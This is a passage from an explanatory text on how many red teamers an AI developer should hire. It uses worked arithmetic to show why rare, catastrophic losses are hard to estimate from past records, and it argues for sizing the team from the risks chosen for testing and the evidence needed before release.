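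That average may be hard to measure. Suppose that 999 of every 1,000 missed fakes cost $100 each, and the other one costs $5 million. The true average is about $5,100, so the platform ought to hire. But a record of 500 missed fakes would have about a 61% chance of containing no $5 million case, and a manager who relied on such a record would put the average at $100 and decide against hiring. If the record included one $5 million case, the manager would overestimate the average at about $10,100, twice the true figure.

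An employer may have no past losses to count for the dangers that red teams study. If a specialist costs $300,000 a year and a disaster would cost $1 billion, the specialist is worth hiring if they reduce the annual chance of disaster by at least 0.03 percentage points. Nobody can observe a change that small. Ten years without a disaster would show, with 95% confidence, only that the annual chance was below about 26%, and the models would have changed completely in that time. A manager who guessed that the specialist reduced the chance by 0.1 points would value the work at $1 million a year, while one who guessed 0.01 points would value it at $100,000. The first would hire the specialist and the second would not, and no test result could show which was right.

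The cost of the disaster is just as uncertain, and much of it may fall on other people. A company can't lose more than it owns, however much damage it causes. If its model could help someone start an epidemic, a company that counts only its own fines, lost customers and legal bills will hire too few red teamers.

Instead of relying on such guesses, a developer can decide which harms it must test for and what evidence it needs before a release, then calculate how many people that takes. In the release example, the developer needs ten red teamers because it chose to put two people on each of five risks for 20 days. Someone who thinks ten is too few can argue for a sixth risk, a third tester for each risk or a later launch.
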